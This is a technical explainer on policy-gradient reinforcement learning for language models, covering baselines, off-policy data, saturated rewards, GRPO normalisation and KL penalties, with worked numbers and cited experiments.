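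Even with this guarantee, learning can be slow. In one simulation with 20 actions, the average reward was about 0.97 for the best action and about 0.95 for the second-best, with noise so large that each reward for the best action was either −2.03 or 3.97. The policy began with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action and continued to favour it for about eight million steps before shifting to the best one.

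Mei and colleagues assume that the learner knows its own mean reward exactly and leave the effect of estimating it as an open question. In practice, the baseline is always an estimate, from either a trained network or a small group of samples.

### Plain gradients don't need the baseline

The ordinary policy gradient has a safeguard that the natural gradient lacks. Its step for a sampled answer a contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as a becomes more probable. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that this is enough for the sampled policy gradient to converge to the best arm of a bandit with probability 1, without a baseline and with any constant step size.

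The proof starts by showing that the learner can't draw only one arm forever. If it did, the other arms' logits would stay finite, and so would that arm's own logit, because its steps shrink quickly enough that their sum is finite. Every arm's probability would then stay above some fixed minimum, so the learner would draw the other arms infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. A longer argument of the same kind shows that the learner must keep drawing the best arm.

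The theorem holds for both positive and negative rewards. Subtracting a constant from every reward gives a bandit with the same best arm, so the theorem also covers constant baselines, including committal ones. Under the plain gradient, then, a constant baseline can't change where training ends. The following table considers a model that keeps drawing the same answer and compares how quickly the combined probability of all other answers can fall. It assumes positive rewards, and the last row follows from multiplying the two shrinking factors.

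| Update | Baseline | Fastest fall after t identical draws | Can a streak last forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | None | Exponential | Yes |
| Natural gradient | Mean reward | 1/t | No |
| Plain gradient | None | 1/t | No |
| Plain gradient | Mean reward | 1/√t | No |

Training that is guaranteed to converge eventually can still take too long. *Small steps no more* also reports simulations with four arms that pay 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 on average, with ten runs of a million steps at each step size. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best reward after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. Earlier theory had guaranteed convergence for such a problem only at step sizes below about 0.00007, so the step sizes tested here are extreme. Chung and colleagues likewise found that the plain gradient with a negative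 baseline could stay near the worse of two arms throughout an experiment, although they too prove that it converges eventually.

In the test with a gap of 10, the plain gradient needs 275,000 average updates whatever the baseline. The natural gradient with a value baseline needed about 22,000 draws, because the first A drawn produced such a large update.

The theorem assumes that no two arms have the same average reward, so it doesn't cover ties, which are common, such as the one between D and E. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the result still holds with ties. The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Small gradients then don't produce correspondingly small steps, which weakens the safeguard in the factor 1 − π(a). *Small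 steps no more* points out that normalised policy gradients, which also rescale their steps, can commit to a bad arm as the natural gradient does. A good baseline may therefore matter more for language models than the theorem suggests, but none of these proofs covers Adam.

### Group means and quantiles

GRPO's group mean estimates the value baseline for one prompt. If six answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean is 0.75. Before any division by the standard deviation, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. The advantages in a group always add to zero, so GRPO can't strengthen every answer it draws, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline does when all rewards are positive.

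Subtracting a baseline doesn't stop common answers from crowding out equally good rare ones. Suppose the six correct answers are four Ds and two Es. With no baseline, D receives a total weight of 4 and E receives 2. With the group mean as the baseline, D receives 1 and E receives 0.5. Both weights are a quarter of what they were, but D still receives twice as much as E.

In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the mean is the wrong baseline for training language models to reason. They distinguish *entropy collapse*, in which the policy becomes nearly deterministic too early, from *entropy explosion*, in which it becomes so random that learning stalls. They observed entropy explosion with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and clips increases in probability less tightly than decreases. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with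 DAPO, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy levelled off. Answers with negative advantages accounted for most of the rise in entropy.

The replacement baseline is a quantile of the group's rewards, set by a number K between 0 and 1. When rewards are only 0 or 1, so is the baseline. With K at 0.4, the baseline is 0 if at most 60% of the group is correct, which gives correct answers a positive advantage and wrong ones an advantage of zero. If more than 60% is correct, the baseline is 1, so wrong answers have a negative advantage and correct ones have an advantage of zero. About 80% of answers have an advantage of zero.

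They changed only the baseline. The table gives pass@1, in per cent, on two sets of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The first three rows use the 8-billion-parameter model, and the last uses a 30-billion-parameter one.

| Training method | AIME 2024, mean | AIME 2024, quantile | AIME 2025, mean | AIME 2025, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO with looser upper clipping | 39.7 | 48.2 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
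| Clip-Cov | 42.4 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| KL-Cov | 44.9 | 44.7 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| GSPO | 43.8 | 47.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 |

With the first method, entropy also stayed stable and accuracy kept rising past the point where it had levelled off. The 8.5-point gain is large, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the gains with KL-Cov, which already controls entropy, are close to zero. Pass@16 with the first method rose only from 71.2% to 71.6% on AIME 2024, so the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

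Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that a higher baseline always makes entropy fall less or rise more after one average update. This can't be correct for on-policy training, because the average update doesn't depend on the baseline. Their derivation changes the logit of each answer a by ηπ(a)(r(a) − b), where η is the step size, but leaves out how that logit changes when the model draws a different answer. Including those draws adds −ηπ(a)(r̄ − b), and b cancels.

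The measured difference must therefore have another source. Sampling noise is one candidate, since Chung and colleagues also found that lower baselines made entropy fall faster. Clipping is another, because it treats positive and negative advantages differently and the baseline determines which answers get which. An ablation supports the clipping explanation. Ignoring wrong answers on hard problems produced nearly all of the benefit with loose upper clipping, but ignoring correct answers on easy problems mattered more with tight clipping. The quantile baseline can push entropy in either direction, and a person has to choose which by setting K. Wu and colleagues use 0.4 when entropy runs high with the existing method and 0.6 when it runs low.

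### Training on old data

The two-line proof fails if the model learns from answers that a different policy produced. This is common, because trainers reuse batches, generate answers on separate machines that run an older copy of the model, or train on stored data. If the answers come from a policy μ, the terms in the proof's sum become μ(a) · ∇ log π(a), and they no longer add up to zero.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of a baseline when the training data come from a policy μ that differs from the policy π being trained. If the trainer applies REINFORCE without correcting for this difference, a baseline c adds the term −c · KL(μ, π) to the loss. A negative baseline therefore pulls π towards μ, and a positive baseline pushes it away. When μ and π are the same, the gradient of this term is zero, which agrees with the proof that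 a baseline does not change the expected gradient on data from the current policy.

For a softmax policy, the baseline changes answer a's logit by an average of αc(π(a) − μ(a)). When c is positive, this raises the logit of any answer that has become more common under the policy than it was in the data. That widens the difference, so a positive baseline can add a feedback loop of its own.

Suppose the trainer in the first example collects data once from the starting policy (10% A, 60% B and 30% C, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0) and keeps training on it. If the baseline c is below every reward, the average update reaches zero where π(a) is proportional to μ(a) · (r(a) − c). With c at −1, that is 13.7% A, 65.8% B and 20.5% C. With c at 0, C disappears and the policy settles at 22% A and 78% B. Either baseline stops the shares of A and B well short of 100%, which no baseline can do on fresh data.

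Subtracting the mean reward of 0.46, which protected the natural gradient from lock-in, causes lock-in here. The average logit changes per step (with α at 1) become 0.054 for A, 0.084 for B and −0.138 for C, and they never shrink, because they depend only on the old data. B's logit gains 0.03 on A's at every step, so the policy locks in on B although A earns more. Its logits grow in proportion to training time, much faster than the logarithmic growth on fresh data.

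| Baseline | Fresh data, natural gradient | Old data, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below all rewards | May lock in on a worse answer | Stops near the policy that produced the data |
| Mean reward | Reaches the best answer | May lock in on a worse answer, with logits growing steadily |

Stopping near the old policy also limits how much the model can improve, and the limit holds only while the trainer keeps using the same data. If the trainer collects new data whenever the policy settles, using a baseline of 0, the ratio of A to B grows by two thirds each round, and A overtakes B in the fourth round. Two equally good answers would keep their ratio, because each round multiplies both by the same factor.

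PPO and GRPO reduce the problem by weighting each answer by π(a)/μ(a). Without clipping, this weighting restores the two-line proof, and the baseline again has no effect on the average. But the weights can become very large, so trainers clip them. Le Roux and colleagues propose clipping them differently depending on the sign of the reward. Answers with positive rewards keep their full weight, while those with negative rewards count less as the model becomes less likely to give them. In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics problems, uncorrected REINFORCE got substantially worse as the data grew older and PPO stopped improving, while their method kept improving. They conclude that choosing a baseline for old data requires considering more than the mean reward. Arnal and colleagues' *Asymmetric REINFORCE* (2025) also treats the baseline as a setting to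 tune.

### When a policy falls into a region of zero reward

A baseline might also help a model escape from behaviour that earns nothing. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, tested this in a simulated auction. In each episode, a bidder took part in five auctions against an opponent who always bid 5. Bids above 5 won, and the best bids were only just above 5, because the winner paid its own bid. Training that pushed bids down towards that level could overshoot, so that the bidder lost all five auctions and earned exactly zero.

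Without a baseline, an episode with zero reward contributes nothing to the REINFORCE update, so a batch in which every episode earns zero leaves the policy unchanged. While the policy still wins sometimes, a positive baseline gives losing episodes negative advantages, so training pushes the policy away from losing bids. Once winning bids have become very rare, though, the baseline provides no information about which direction leads back to them.

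Kumar and colleagues trained each configuration three times and compared REINFORCE with and without a learned baseline. "High" in the table means an average reward of at least 5, out of a possible 25, over the last 100 rounds of training. ReLU and softplus are functions that turn the network's output into a bid. ReLU cuts off sharply at zero, while softplus flattens out smoothly.

| Output and optimiser | Without baseline | With baseline |
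|---|---|---|
| ReLU, SGD, rate 10⁻⁷ | 3 collapsed early | 3 collapsed early |
| ReLU, SGD, rate 10⁻⁶ | 2 collapsed early, 1 stayed low | 2 collapsed early, 1 stayed low |
| ReLU, SGD, rate 10⁻⁵ | 3 never learned | 3 never learned |
| Softplus, SGD, rate 10⁻⁵ | 3 high, with frequent drops | 3 high, steadier |
| Softplus, SGD, rate 10⁻⁴ | 2 collapsed, 1 never learned | 2 never learned, 1 numerical failure |
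| Softplus, Adam, rate 10⁻² | 2 high, 1 collapsed early | 2 high, 1 stayed low |
| ReLU, SGD with adaptive steps, three settings | 9 high | 9 high |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps proportional to the gradient. The adaptive version in the last row limits the total length of each step.

Kumar and colleagues write that the baseline "substantially stabilizes" learning with fixed step sizes, but the evidence comes mainly from the fourth row. In that row, reward kept falling and recovering without a baseline, and adding one greatly reduced the drops. The baseline changed no outcome in the first three rows. Limiting the step length prevented collapse in all 18 runs, with or without a baseline. Three runs per setting are too few to establish small differences, but the contrast between the first three rows and the last is large enough to suggest that step size mattered more than the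 baseline in this auction.

Learned value estimates can also do harm when they are used as more than a baseline. Kumar and colleagues tested an actor-critic method, in which a network's estimate of future reward replaces part of the reward the bidder received. The two-line proof doesn't cover this, because the estimate depends on what the bidder just did. At one learning rate, all three runs improved substantially and then collapsed. The researchers repeated one of these runs and checked the network's estimates shortly before the collapse. Bids just above 5 were really worth about 15 and losing bids about 10, but the network's estimates implied about −5 and 0 respectively, so the updates favoured losing bids.

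### The kind of runaway a baseline limits

A baseline can limit lock-in through bad luck, where a model happens to sample a mediocre answer several times early in training and strengthens it each time just because its reward is positive. With natural-gradient updates on fresh data, there is a real chance that this lock-in becomes permanent, and the value baseline eliminates it. With plain gradient updates, the baseline reduces the noise that starts such streaks, though they would eventually end even without it.

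A baseline doesn't prevent the policy from concentrating on one output. GRPO subtracts the group mean at every step, yet in all 15 simulated GRPO runs described earlier, one of three equally correct outputs came to dominate. A baseline also doesn't bound the logits, since their average growth on fresh data is the same with any baseline.

A baseline also can't correct a reward that favours the wrong answer. If the scoring system mistakenly gives C a reward of 2, the starting policy's mean reward is 1.06, so A has an advantage of −0.06 and C one of 0.94. Drawing A would have strengthened it without a baseline, but subtracting the mean reward means that drawing A weakens it from the first step.

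## When rewards stop varying

When every answer earns the same reward, subtracting the mean reward leaves every advantage at zero. Updates should therefore stop once a behaviour always earns full reward. This could limit runaway growth, depending on how quickly the updates shrink and whether anything in ordinary training keeps them going.

### Three ways an update can shrink

On average, an update changes answer a's logit by α · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄). Three situations make this change small, and they are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

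The reward may be near its ceiling. Suppose the model answers D 50% of the time, E 49% and F 1%, and only F is wrong. The mean reward is 0.99, so with α at 1 the average update raises D's logit by 0.005, compared with 0.15 when F's share was 30%. The policy is still far from deterministic, because its answers are split almost evenly between D and E.

A sampled group is uniform when all its answers earn the same reward. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its average reward is near the floor, and 92% of groups of eight answers will contain only failures. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, even if the model fails in hundreds of different ways. GRPO's advantage formula divides zero by zero for a uniform group, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero by convention.

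The softmax may be nearly deterministic. When B's logit is 10 higher than A's, the model almost always gives B and receives a reward of about 0.6, well below the maximum of 1. The average update raises A's logit by only 0.000018 because the model gives A so rarely.

In all three situations, the reward's standard deviation under the policy is small. For a policy with one logit per answer, this directly limits the update. The squared length of the average update, divided by α², is

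Σ π(a)² · (r(a) − r̄)² ≤ Σ π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)² = SD²

because a probability is never smaller than its own square. The whole update is therefore at most α times the standard deviation.

### The bound for language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar result for models whose answers share weights. For rewards between −1 and 1,

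‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · SD^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ measures how much a small change in the weights can move the logits. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The mean reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the gradient vanishes whether the model always fails or always succeeds.

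The gradient also has a tighter bound, proportional to the standard deviation itself rather than its 2/3 power. The gradient is the average of (r − r̄) · ∇ log π. The length of ∇ log π is at most √2 · L · γ, and the average size of r − r̄ is at most the standard deviation, so the gradient is no longer than the product of these two limits. Both bounds are upper bounds, so a large standard deviation doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

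Razin and colleagues show that PPO's gradient vanishes in the same way at the start of each batch. Supervised training doesn't have this problem, because it raises the probability of a supplied answer whether or not the model would have sampled it.

They tested the effect on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen) had many prompts on which the model's reward was low and hardly varied before training. The model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its attempts scored badly. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and how much training changed that reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning but only 0.05 for supervised training.

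Poor exploration could have explained these results, so Razin and colleagues also built small classification problems on which they could calculate the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs whose rewards initially had a small standard deviation, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

They then tried several remedies on NarrativeQA:

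| Training | Reward on training prompts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Sampling temperature 1.5, 2 or 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised training first | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's update, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus flattens the distribution, but there are so many possible texts that the extra variety rarely includes a better answer. Supervised training makes the model more likely to sample good answers. Even with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, later reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training.

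Razin and colleagues thought near-deterministic policies were unlikely to be a problem for language models, "barring extreme cases". Later work on reasoning models gives more reason for concern. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how entropy collapse makes sampled answers increasingly alike, so that their advantages no longer distinguish between them and training stagnates. Its formula for how an update changes a token's entropy contains the factor π(1 − π), where π is the token's probability. This factor is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%.

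Supervised training can also be overdone. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates that 85% of GRPO groups had zero gradient at the worst point of training, which left the policy "effectively frozen".

### Eight answers at 99% success

Suppose a model solves a problem 99% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers per group. All eight are correct in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸), and these groups produce no reward-driven update. Another 7.5% of groups contain exactly one failure. Their mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success has an advantage of +0.38 and the failure has an advantage of −2.65. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.125 and −0.875.

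Training at this stage therefore has long stretches without updates, broken by occasional large corrections. The division makes each correction about three times as large, which partly offsets how rarely corrections occur.

How much this weakens the brake depends on the size of the group. If we treat success and failure as two actions with one logit each, the average push on each logit has a simple form. Without the division, it equals the average variance of rewards within a group. With the division, it equals the average standard deviation. This gives the following figures, with α at 1:

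| Success rate | Uniform groups of eight | Push without division | Push with division | Push with division, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.219 | 0.464 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.079 | 0.209 | 0.300 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.0087 | 0.026 | 0.099 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.00087 | 0.0026 | 0.032 |

As the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, the push falls by a factor of 25 without division. With division, it falls by a factor of 18 in groups of eight and would fall by a factor of only 5 in a very large group. Division therefore reduces the decline modestly in groups of eight and much more in large groups.

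In a group of eight with a mix of 0 and 1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies advantages by between 2 (four successes and four failures) and 3.02 (one answer that differs from the rest). *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports average multipliers within this range in real training, 2.84 for its hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, counting only groups with mixed rewards. The hardest prompts produced usable updates in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

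However, uniform groups didn't fully explain why the hard prompts improved slowly. Of the 156 hard prompts examined, 35 improved slowly despite having at least as many usable updates as the average learnable prompt. A prompt can therefore be difficult to learn even when its rewards vary.

The division also gives tiny reward differences the same influence as large ones. If seven answers earn 1 and the eighth earns 0.999, the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, but it matters only when the standard deviation is comparably small.)

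A minor part of the reward can therefore determine the whole update once the main part stops varying. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses the reward δ · accuracy + (1 − δ) · diversity. When all answers in a group are equally accurate, centring removes the accuracy term, and the factor 1 − δ cancels between the numerator and denominator of the normalised advantage. Even a diversity weight of 1% then produces full-size updates in that group. A small bonus for length or style would have the same effect, whether or not this was intended.

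### How fast the last mistakes disappear

Rad and colleagues calculate the decay rates for GRPO with very large groups. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate. With a perfect grader, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and once p is small the division turns an average update proportional to p² into one proportional to p^(3/2):

dp/dt ≈ −η · p^(3/2), which gives p ≈ 4/(ηt)²

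The error therefore falls in proportion to 1/t² with the division, rather than 1/t as under the plain gradient. Ten times as much training then reduces the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold and widens the logit gap by about 4.6 instead of 2.3. The gap has no finite limit in either case.

The 1/t² rate can't last with groups of ordinary size. As the error approaches zero, so does the standard deviation under the policy. But a mixed group of eight always has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so dividing by it can't enlarge the updates indefinitely. In the last two rows of the table, failures become ten times rarer, and the push falls about tenfold in groups of eight but only about threefold in a very large group. Once most groups are uniform, the error again falls in proportion to 1/t, though about three times faster than without the division.

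A grader that sometimes rejects correct answers also restores the 1/t rate, even in very large groups. Rewards then keep varying after the model stops giving wrong answers, so their standard deviation settles above zero and dividing by it no longer speeds up the end of training.

Such a grader keeps the updates from fading. If it rejects 10% of correct answers, about 57% of groups of eight will still have mixed rewards when every answer is correct. The updates from these groups have no consistent direction, but they strengthen some correct answers and weaken others by chance. The random drift between equally good answers therefore continues after the model has stopped making mistakes.

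### Why entrenched behaviour is hard to unlearn

Once a behaviour dominates, updates become so small that it nearly stops growing, and they are just as small when the trainer wants to reverse it. Rad and colleagues note that training moves slowly both when the model almost always succeeds and when it almost always fails. If the reward changes, a policy that almost always succeeded will now almost always fail.

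Suppose D and E start at 50% each and only D earns a reward. With α at 0.1, E falls to 0.1% after about 5,060 average updates. If the trainer then rewards only E, the updates follow the same path backwards, and the two answers are level again after about another 5,060. If the first phase had lasted about 50,000 updates, the return would also take about 50,000. The extra training would have raised D's probability only from 99.9% to 99.99%, a difference that ordinary testing could easily miss.

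Penalising D more heavily doesn't solve this under GRPO. If D's reward is −10, a group of eight Ds has a mean reward of −10, and every advantage is still zero. When E has a probability of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups contain only Ds. The larger penalty would increase the updates from the remaining groups, but GRPO divides their advantages by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the increase.

Supervised training is much faster. If the trainer supplies E as the correct answer, each step closes the gap by nearly 2α while D dominates. At the same learning rate, E needs about 40 steps to return from 0.1% to 50%, and about 50 from 0.01%.

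Razin and colleagues prove this contrast for a linear model trained with small steps. If SD is the initial standard deviation of the reward, reinforcement learning needs at least on the order of 1/SD² time to make the correct answer the most likely one, while supervised training needs at most on the order of ln(1/SD). The model is simplified, but the result helps explain why so few labelled examples made such a difference in their experiments.

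### Discarding uniform groups

Developers often treat fading updates as wasted computation and try to avoid them. In the *DAPO* (2025) experiments, the number of prompts that the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer prompts that produced an update. This made the gradient smaller and noisier. To fix this, DAPO uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draws more until the batch is full.

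DAPO used batches of 512 prompts with 16 answers each. If the model solved every prompt 99% of the time, only about 15% of the groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers and therefore have nonzero advantages. Filling one batch with these groups would require about 3,450 prompts.

With filtering, nearly every surviving group late in training contains exactly one failure. For a single prompt, each such group widens the logit gap by the same amount, so the gap grows in proportion to the number of updates instead of its logarithm. With α at 0.1, going from 99% to 99.9% success takes about 50 filtered updates, compared with about 1,200 unfiltered ones. Progress per generated answer is no faster, because the trainer discards more and more answers to produce each update. Saturation therefore slows logit growth only to the extent that sampling is limited.

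When the developers added dynamic sampling to an otherwise complete system, the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any single addition. But they added the techniques one after another, so the result doesn't show what dynamic sampling would achieve alone.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO still discards most groups from very hard and nearly solved prompts, because it samples the same number of answers for each prompt. Training then concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. This is compatible with the calculation above, since filtering keeps the batch full without ensuring that any particular prompt appears in it. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes adapting the number of samples to the prompt, which makes rare successes on hard problems more likely to contribute to training.

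### Updates without reward differences

Other methods keep groups in which every answer has the same reward and create a learning signal for them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several, including RL-ZVP, which calculates nonzero advantages for these groups from the entropy of individual tokens. LENS penalises a wrong answer more when the model is more confident in it.

These signals could have opposite effects on runaway reinforcement. Penalising confident mistakes works against an entrenched wrong behaviour. Giving positive advantages to a group that is already entirely correct would keep strengthening a behaviour after reward differences had disappeared, removing a limit on reinforcement when it is most needed.

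In practice, the benefit of RL-ZVP and LENS appears small. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added each method separately to GRPO with a buffer of replayed prompts, and tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters on text, image and video tasks. The GRPO baseline scored 28.7 and 47.4 on the text tasks, and both methods scored close to it. The paper proposes a competing method, which scored higher than either, so an independent test would be more convincing.

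### What the optimiser does to small gradients

Adam's rescaling of small gradients does not fully offset the slowdown from saturated rewards, because it applies to the combined gradient of a batch. When only some prompts have saturated, their contribution remains small relative to that of the others. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, which used Adam, prompts with vanishing gradients still hardly improved.

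If every prompt saturates, however, and all gradients become and remain ten times smaller, Adam's measure of their size eventually shrinks too, and the steps return to their former length. Adam also magnifies rare updates. With its standard settings, a single gradient after a long run of zeros moves a parameter by about 30 times the learning rate in total, spread over the following steps, whereas a steady gradient moves it by about one learning rate per step. The size of the single gradient hardly affects this total unless it is so small that the constant in Adam's denominator dominates.

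A model that fails once in a thousand attempts could still change substantially after each failure. Its behaviour on a saturated prompt can also keep changing because updates for other prompts alter the same weights.

### Change after training accuracy saturates

One could test complete saturation by training a model on a single problem until it almost always succeeds, and then continuing to train it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers for each copy.

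The problem asked for a wind speed, and the grader accepted only 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6%. Training still shifted the model to 12.8, and training accuracy saturated before step 100. In another run, the grader accepted only the wrong answer 4, and training accuracy saturated again. The reward stops varying once the model reliably gives the answer the grader accepts, even if that answer is wrong.

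The model kept changing after that point. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus caused this by keeping the model from becoming perfectly reliable. Even at 99.9% success, 1,024 answers per step contain one failure on average. That failure usually gives one of the 128 groups mixed rewards and has an advantage of about −2.65. They observed that the policy-gradient term stayed above zero after step 100. Without the entropy bonus, scores improved little beyond step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8.

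However, some of the later improvement may have come directly from the entropy bonus rather than the reward. Training with the bonus alone raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 63.4%. Much of the gain from training on one problem came from learning to present answers in the format that the grader expected.

The answers to the training problem changed more. After about 1,400 steps, the model began mixing the correct calculation with long passages of unintelligible text in several languages. It still gave the rewarded answer, and its answers to test problems remained readable. The grader checked only the final result, so the reward stayed constant while the model's behaviour kept changing.

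When rewards don't vary at all, the other terms in the objective determine the updates. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that the same model solved in all 512 attempts or in none. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mainly restricted how far the policy could move from the reference model.

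## What a KL penalty does to the final policy

Baselines and saturated rewards affect how training moves, but on fresh data neither changes which policy earns the most. A KL penalty does change it, because the trainer now maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

and the best policy under this objective stops short of certainty.

### The best policy under the penalty

To find the best policy, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r(a)/β), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

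π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all answers. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on a family of generative models known as flow-matching models, gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r(a) cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only policy that maximises J.

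In the first example, the reference model gives A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%, and the rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 99.97% | 0.03% | about 1 in 24 billion |

When β is 1, B becomes more common than it was before training, even though A gets a higher reward. A strong penalty can therefore cause mild lock-in by itself, because it keeps the policy close to a reference model that already gave B, the second-best answer, a higher probability than A.

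### A limit on the odds

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result in logarithms:

ln(π*(a)/π*(b)) = ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

At the optimum, the log-odds between two answers differ from their reference value by the reward gap divided by β. For a softmax policy, the log-odds are the gap between the two logits, so the penalty gives that gap a finite end point, which neither a baseline nor reward saturation can do.

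The average update shows how training stops there. With the penalty, the formula from earlier keeps its shape, but an adjusted reward replaces the reward:

s(a) = r(a) − β · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))

average change in z(a) = α · π(a) · (s(a) − s̄)

An answer's adjusted reward falls as the answer becomes more common than it was in the reference model. At π*, every answer has the same adjusted reward, β ln Z, so the average update is zero.

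Answers that earn equal rewards keep their reference ratio at the optimum, whatever β is. D and E, which started at 50% and 20%, should end at about 71% and 29%. The penalty therefore cancels the winner-take-all effect at the optimum, but D still pulls ahead early in training because its logit moves faster. If D has reached 97% and E has fallen to 3%, then with β at 0.04, D's adjusted reward is about 0.1 lower than E's, and the average update starts to shift probability back to E.

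The KL penalty can therefore reverse growth, but slowly. In the earlier test, where B leads A by a logit gap of 10, suppose the reference model produces B six times as often as A. A penalty with β = 0.04 then initially raises A's advantage over B from 0.4 to about 0.73. The factor π(A) is still tiny, so A takes about 160,000 steps to recover, compared with 275,000 without a penalty.

The outcome is different if the reference model already gives B almost every time. If its log-odds favour B by 10 and β is 0.04, the reward gap of 0.4 shifts the log-odds by 10 towards A, so the best policy gives A and B equally often. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives A only about 0.25% of the time, and further training at that setting would never make A the usual answer.

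### How loose the limit is

A KL penalty can set a finite limit that is still too high to keep a rare behaviour from becoming dominant. With β at 0.04 and a reward gap of 1, the odds between two behaviours can rise by a factor of e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. Suppose the reference model shows a behaviour once in 100 million answers, and that behaviour earns 1 while everything else earns 0. Its odds at the optimum are about 720 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

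The penalty does not prevent such a move because it is smaller than the reward gained. Moving all probability onto an answer with reference probability x gives a KL divergence of ln(1/x), which is 18.4 when x is 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by the coefficient of 0.04 gives a penalty of 0.74, while the move gains almost a full point of reward. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how unusual the behaviour was.

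Training would seldom reach this optimum, because the model would hardly ever sample the behaviour. That protection disappears if anything else makes the behaviour common enough to sample.

Published values of β range over several orders of magnitude. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested values from 0.05 to 1 on mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) used 0.1 in training. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as commonly used.

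| β | Largest change in odds for a reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | 28 times |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁸ times |
| 0.04 | 7 × 10¹⁰ times |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ times |
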